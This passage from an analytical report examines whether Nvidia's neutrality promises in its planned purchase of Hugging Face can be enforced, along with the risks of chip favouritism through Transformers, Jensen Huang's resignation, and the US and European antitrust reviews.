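| Hugging Face stays an open platform | Yes | Yes | What counts as "open", and what to charge for |
| People can upload and download the models and datasets they choose | Yes | In similar words | Which models visitors see first |
| Other chip makers stay supported | Yes | Yes | How soon and how well new models run on their chips |
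| Nobody has to use Nvidia computing | No | Yes | Whether Nvidia computing is the default or the cheapest option |

Inside the Suits treats the fourth commitment as Huang's own because he posted it on his X account, and points out that he no longer works at Nvidia. But Huang included the same sentence in his announcement on Nvidia's corporate blog, where he was writing for the company. In that announcement, he also promised that developers could choose their own cloud provider and programming framework.

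None of the four promises limits what Nvidia may learn from the Hub. Naveen Chhabra, the Forrester analyst, expects Nvidia to use it to spot popular models and designs early. Hugging Face also stores private models for paying customers, some of whom presumably use or make competing chips. Its contracts with those customers may stop Nvidia from looking at their files. But Nvidia could study which chips people rent and which models they run on them without breaking its promises.

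### What the promises oblige Nvidia to do

Companies file 8-Ks to inform investors. If Nvidia had secretly planned in September to drop support for AMD's chips, its statement would have been misleading. The Securities and Exchange Commission could then take action, and shareholders who had lost money because of the statement could sue.

The filing gives the Hub's users much less protection. It isn't a contract with them, so a developer who owns AMD chips could not sue to make Nvidia support those chips. Nvidia would not have misled anyone if it meant what it said in 2026 and changed its mind in 2028. US law also protects many statements about a company's future plans if the company publishes suitable warnings with them.

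The blog post is less formal than the 8-K, but its legal force isn't very different. Securities law also covers misleading statements that a company makes to investors outside its filings, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public. A developer who had relied on the post could try to sue, but courts usually look for a definite promise and a measurable loss. "Open platform" is too vague to help such a case much. Huang's promise that nobody will need Nvidia computing is the most definite of the four promises and the only one missing from the 8-K.

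The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face* (2026) describes continued free access as one of "the terms of the deal", which suggests that the purchase contract requires it. But the article summarizes Nvidia's filing, and a company can announce a plan in a filing without putting it in the contract. Even if the contract did include the promises, the sellers would normally hold the right to enforce them, and they will already have been paid and left.

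Competition authorities could give the promises much more force by making them conditions of approval. According to noze, conditions on purchases like this one typically concern interoperability and equal access. An authority could, for example, require Hugging Face to give AMD's engineers the same information as Nvidia's. It could also appoint someone to check compliance and penalize Nvidia for breaking the rule.

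China's competition authority approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox in 2020 on conditions that included fair treatment of Chinese customers. In 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken those conditions. The authority could hold Nvidia to account for them, but so far nobody has that power over Nvidia's promises about Hugging Face.

Governments could also make one of the promises impossible to keep. If the United States banned Chinese models, Hugging Face could no longer let Americans download any model they chose, whoever owned the company.

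### How Nvidia could favour its own chips

The critics mainly worry that Nvidia could make the Hub favour its own chips without closing anything. Eric Hartford, the developer of Dolphin, told Forlini that this could happen through Transformers, Hugging Face's free library for running models.

A new model often has a design that existing software cannot run. Its maker, or an engineer at Hugging Face, writes code for the new design, and Hugging Face's staff decide when to add it to Transformers. Developers of many other programs then build on that code. Making the model run fast takes further work for each type of chip. Somebody has to decide which chips come first, and a popular model may attract most of its users before it runs fast on the others.

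Suppose an important model runs at full speed on Nvidia's chips the day it comes out, but at half speed on AMD's for the first six weeks. Anyone can download it, AMD's chips are supported, and nobody has to use Nvidia's. Nvidia has kept all four promises. But a company choosing hardware that month would probably buy from Nvidia and might keep the chips for years.

Hartford thinks ownership alone creates this incentive, so he doesn't expect anyone to give an order. In the version Forlini describes, Hugging Face's engineers are even less involved, and model makers design for Nvidia hardware because that is the easiest way to launch on the Hub. An investigator would find it very hard to trace that to a decision by Nvidia.

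It would also be hard to prove bias from a single delay. Hugging Face already had good reason to support Nvidia's chips first, because most of its users had them. A fairer test would compare how long AMD and Intel users waited for new models before and after the takeover. Inside the Suits plans a simpler test, checking a year after closing whether people can still upload, download and run a model built for AMD or Intel chips "on equal footing".

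Model makers have a similar worry. Nvidia publishes its own models on the Hub, and Forlini notes that as the owner it could advertise them there. It may soon have more models to advertise, since Stan reported in October that Nvidia was in talks to buy or invest more in Reflection AI, another maker of open models. Nvidia's promise to support models "from every model builder" would not stop it from putting its own models at the top of the page.

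Two analysts quoted by Fierce Network raised other doubts. David Linthicum thought the companies' cultures might be too different, and Jason Andersen of Moor Insights and Strategy wondered how Nvidia would make a business out of other people's models and datasets. Andersen's question matters more for neutrality, because if Nvidia cannot earn a reasonable return from subscriptions and computer rentals, it will have more reason to seek one through chip sales.

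### Could users take the code and leave?

Defenders of the sale can reply that Transformers is open source, so anyone may copy it, change it and publish a rival version, called a fork. If Hugging Face started neglecting AMD's chips, AMD could pay its own engineers to maintain a fork that supported the chips properly.

AMD might not need to go that far. It can write the missing code and offer it to Hugging Face, whose staff review such contributions in public on GitHub. If they kept rejecting good code from AMD while accepting similar code from Nvidia, anyone could see it. This is probably a better protection than anything Nvidia promised in September, although it works better against open refusals than against delays, since a reviewer who takes an extra month may just be busy.

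Developers forking Transformers could copy the code more easily than they could replace the people who maintain it. They would have to find other engineers who understood hundreds of model designs and could add new ones within days. Nvidia is offering Hugging Face's staff up to $1 billion in shares to stay.

A fork of the library also wouldn't replace the Hub. Somebody would have to pay to store and deliver the files, and users would need new accounts and access permissions. They would lose the download counts and discussions that help people decide which models to trust.

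The library also has default settings, such as its built-in link to huggingface.co. Noze calls the option to change this link the sort of detail "nobody configures until they need it". A fork could have a different default, but existing programs would keep contacting Hugging Face until somebody changed them.

Noze also says people could lose the instructions published alongside models. When the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, the model's page on the Hub explained how to run it on Huawei's Ascend chips. Those instructions were in a separate text file, so anyone who copied only the weights would have had to work out the method again. Noze suggests watching three things that developers can check without trusting anyone at Nvidia: whether model pages still accept instructions for any company's chips, whether users can still point the library at another site, and whether the Hub keeps the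 interface that existing programs use.

The option to leave therefore protects large companies better than it protects most users. AMD or Google could afford to maintain a fork and host its own models, but a student who downloads one model a month will use whichever site the software contacts by default.

### Huang's resignation

Nvidia's board accepted Huang's resignation as president, chief executive and director on 11 November 2026, with immediate effect. The resignation followed press allegations about his personal conduct, but Nvidia gave no reason when it announced his departure the next day. Colette Kress, finance chief since 2013, became interim chief executive while the board looks for a permanent successor inside and outside the company. Harvey Jones, a former head of the chip-design software company Synopsys, became the board's first chair.

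Huang seems unlikely to return. *Nvidia board rules out Jensen Huang's return as CEO during earnings call* (Duffy and Towfighi, 2026) reported on 17 November that the board would not reinstate him.

Delangue wrote on X that it was a very sad day and that Hugging Face would fight for open-source AI harder than ever, because the cause was too important to slow down now, according to Le Monde Informatique, which quotes the post in French. In the quoted passage, he mentions neither the sale nor Nvidia's promises. He may have had little choice, since he had signed a contract with Nvidia and regulators were already looking at it.

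Hugging Face probably couldn't have withdrawn just because Huang left. The contract is with Nvidia, and a change of chief executive at the buyer doesn't normally release the seller. Hugging Face's shareholders also had little reason to withdraw. Le Monde Informatique says that Nvidia will pay their $11.9 billion in cash, so they would lose nothing if Nvidia's share price fell. Hugging Face's employees could lose money, because their retention awards are in Nvidia shares.

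Inside the Suits found no mention of Hugging Face in the 8-K about the resignation or in the attached press release. Kress addressed the subject on 17 November, on her first analyst call as interim chief executive. IT168's *英伟达最新表态：黄仁勋辞职后，开源AI的策略不变* (2026) reports that she said Nvidia wanted a thriving open-model ecosystem and would work with Hugging Face to expand its platform and make AI more open, capable and accessible. Huang had ended his September announcement with almost the same words.

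She also gave a commercial reason to continue. The weekly volume of text that AI models processed through OpenRouter, a request-routing service, had risen 35-fold in a year, and she described Nvidia's Nemotron as the most widely used American open model there. Nvidia's interest in open models evidently doesn't depend only on Huang's enthusiasm.

But in IT168's account, Kress doesn't repeat the promises about other companies' chips, and none of the analysts asked her directly about the purchase. Her statement is good evidence that Nvidia still meant to buy Hugging Face, but weaker evidence of how Nvidia will run it, especially as a permanent chief executive may have other plans.

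In *Open-source AI without Jensen*, Nathan Lambert (2026), who writes a newsletter about open models, calls the resignation a major setback for open models in the United States. He agrees that Nvidia still has a financial reason to support them, because it doesn't want to depend on a few big customers that are designing their own chips. But he describes open models as one of Huang's "founder-style bets". He expects Nvidia to focus on stability and delivering its orders over the next two years, and thinks its generous funding for open models will very likely dry up.

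If Lambert is right, Nvidia might leave the Hub neutral but spend little on it, which is a different problem from the one Hartford describes. Delangue had justified the sale by saying that open-source AI needed more resources, and a founder can usually spend more easily than an interim chief executive on projects with no quick return. But Lambert is guessing about future budgets, and Hugging Face is cheap for Nvidia to run. Even $500 million a year would be less than one day of the profit Nvidia reported in August.

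Huang made the four commitments on Nvidia's behalf, so his departure doesn't cancel them. But the company is losing the person whom journalists and developers would most naturally have blamed if it broke them. Delangue's confidence in Nvidia was based partly on what Huang did over the summer, so he will now have to build the same trust with Huang's successor.

### The US inquiry

According to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026), Reuters based its 28 October report of the Justice Department's inquiry on two people familiar with the matter, and CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry. Besides asking about a key distribution point, officials were asking whether Nvidia could use Hugging Face to hurt rivals, according to Stan. That concern is close to Hartford's worry about Transformers.

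The department declined to comment on the case but told reporters it would "continue to prioritize advancement of Super Intelligence", the White House's term for AI. This sounds as if the government is eager to help AI companies and isn't about to sue the largest of them, but it doesn't commit the department to anything.

Its questions are part of a wider investigation into Nvidia that began under President Biden. According to a summary of the Reuters report by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, officials have examined whether Nvidia offered customers more of its scarce chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. They have also looked at Nvidia's purchases of Run:ai, which makes software for using AI chips more efficiently, and SchedMD, which develops open-source software for scheduling work on supercomputers. Wallstreetcn adds that an investigation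 isn't evidence of wrongdoing and doesn't necessarily lead to a lawsuit.

SchedMD is the closest parallel to Hugging Face. Nvidia bought it in 2025, AI specialists worried about losing access to its software, and Nvidia promised to keep the software open. Before officials have to decide on Hugging Face, Nvidia's treatment of competitors' customers at SchedMD could give them some evidence of whether it keeps its promises.

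Large US takeovers normally have a 30-day waiting period after the companies notify the government. If officials want to look further, they can issue a "second request" for documents and data, which stops the companies from closing the deal until they have complied and a further waiting period has passed. As of 29 October, the department had announced neither a second request nor a formal challenge, according to *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* (方, 2026).

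That is only mildly reassuring for Nvidia. The department doesn't usually announce second requests, so outsiders often learn of them from the companies. On 4 December Nvidia was still waiting for approval and still aimed to close in the first half of 2027, which leaves room for a long review.

### Europe and Britain

It is less clear whether anyone in Europe is reviewing the purchase. Neither Stan nor Wallstreetcn mentions a merger review by the European Commission, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority or the French competition authority. Stan mentions an antitrust investigation of Nvidia in France, but it is separate from the purchase.

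Hugging Face is probably too small for an automatic EU review. Even under the lower of the EU's two main tests, at least two of the companies involved must each have annual EU sales of more than €100 million. Hugging Face's worldwide revenue in the year to August was probably about $95 million. French rules also depend on local sales, and Hugging Face's sales in France can only be a fraction of its total.

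A member state with the power to examine smaller takeovers could still refer the case to the Commission. Italy did this in 2024 with Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, which the Commission then approved. Companies don't have to notify the British authority of a takeover, but it can open a case itself if the purchase meets its legal tests. Officials in either place may be talking to the companies privately, as they often do for months before a formal review.

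### The comparison with Arm

Nvidia's attempt to buy the chip designer Arm is a warning that an agreed deal can fail before closing. The Federal Trade Commission sued to block that purchase in December 2021, and the companies ended the agreement on 8 February 2022 (NVIDIA, 2022).

Nvidia had also promised to keep Arm neutral and to go on licensing its designs to everyone, including Nvidia's competitors, but the Commission sued anyway. Regulators may therefore give little weight to a public promise unless they can enforce it.

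The case against the Hugging Face purchase is weaker in other respects. Noze points out that Nvidia's rivals needed Arm's designs to make their chips, whereas Hugging Face distributes models to users. AMD can build and sell a chip without Hugging Face's permission. A biased owner could make that chip less attractive, but AMD could improve the software or pay others to do so.

AMD, Intel and Qualcomm would be the most natural companies to complain to regulators, and the money they would receive as shareholders if the sale goes through is unlikely to stop them. Each would get about $69 million if the nine investors in the 2023 round invested equal amounts and kept their shares. That is small compared with what they could lose if new AI models always ran best on Nvidia's chips.
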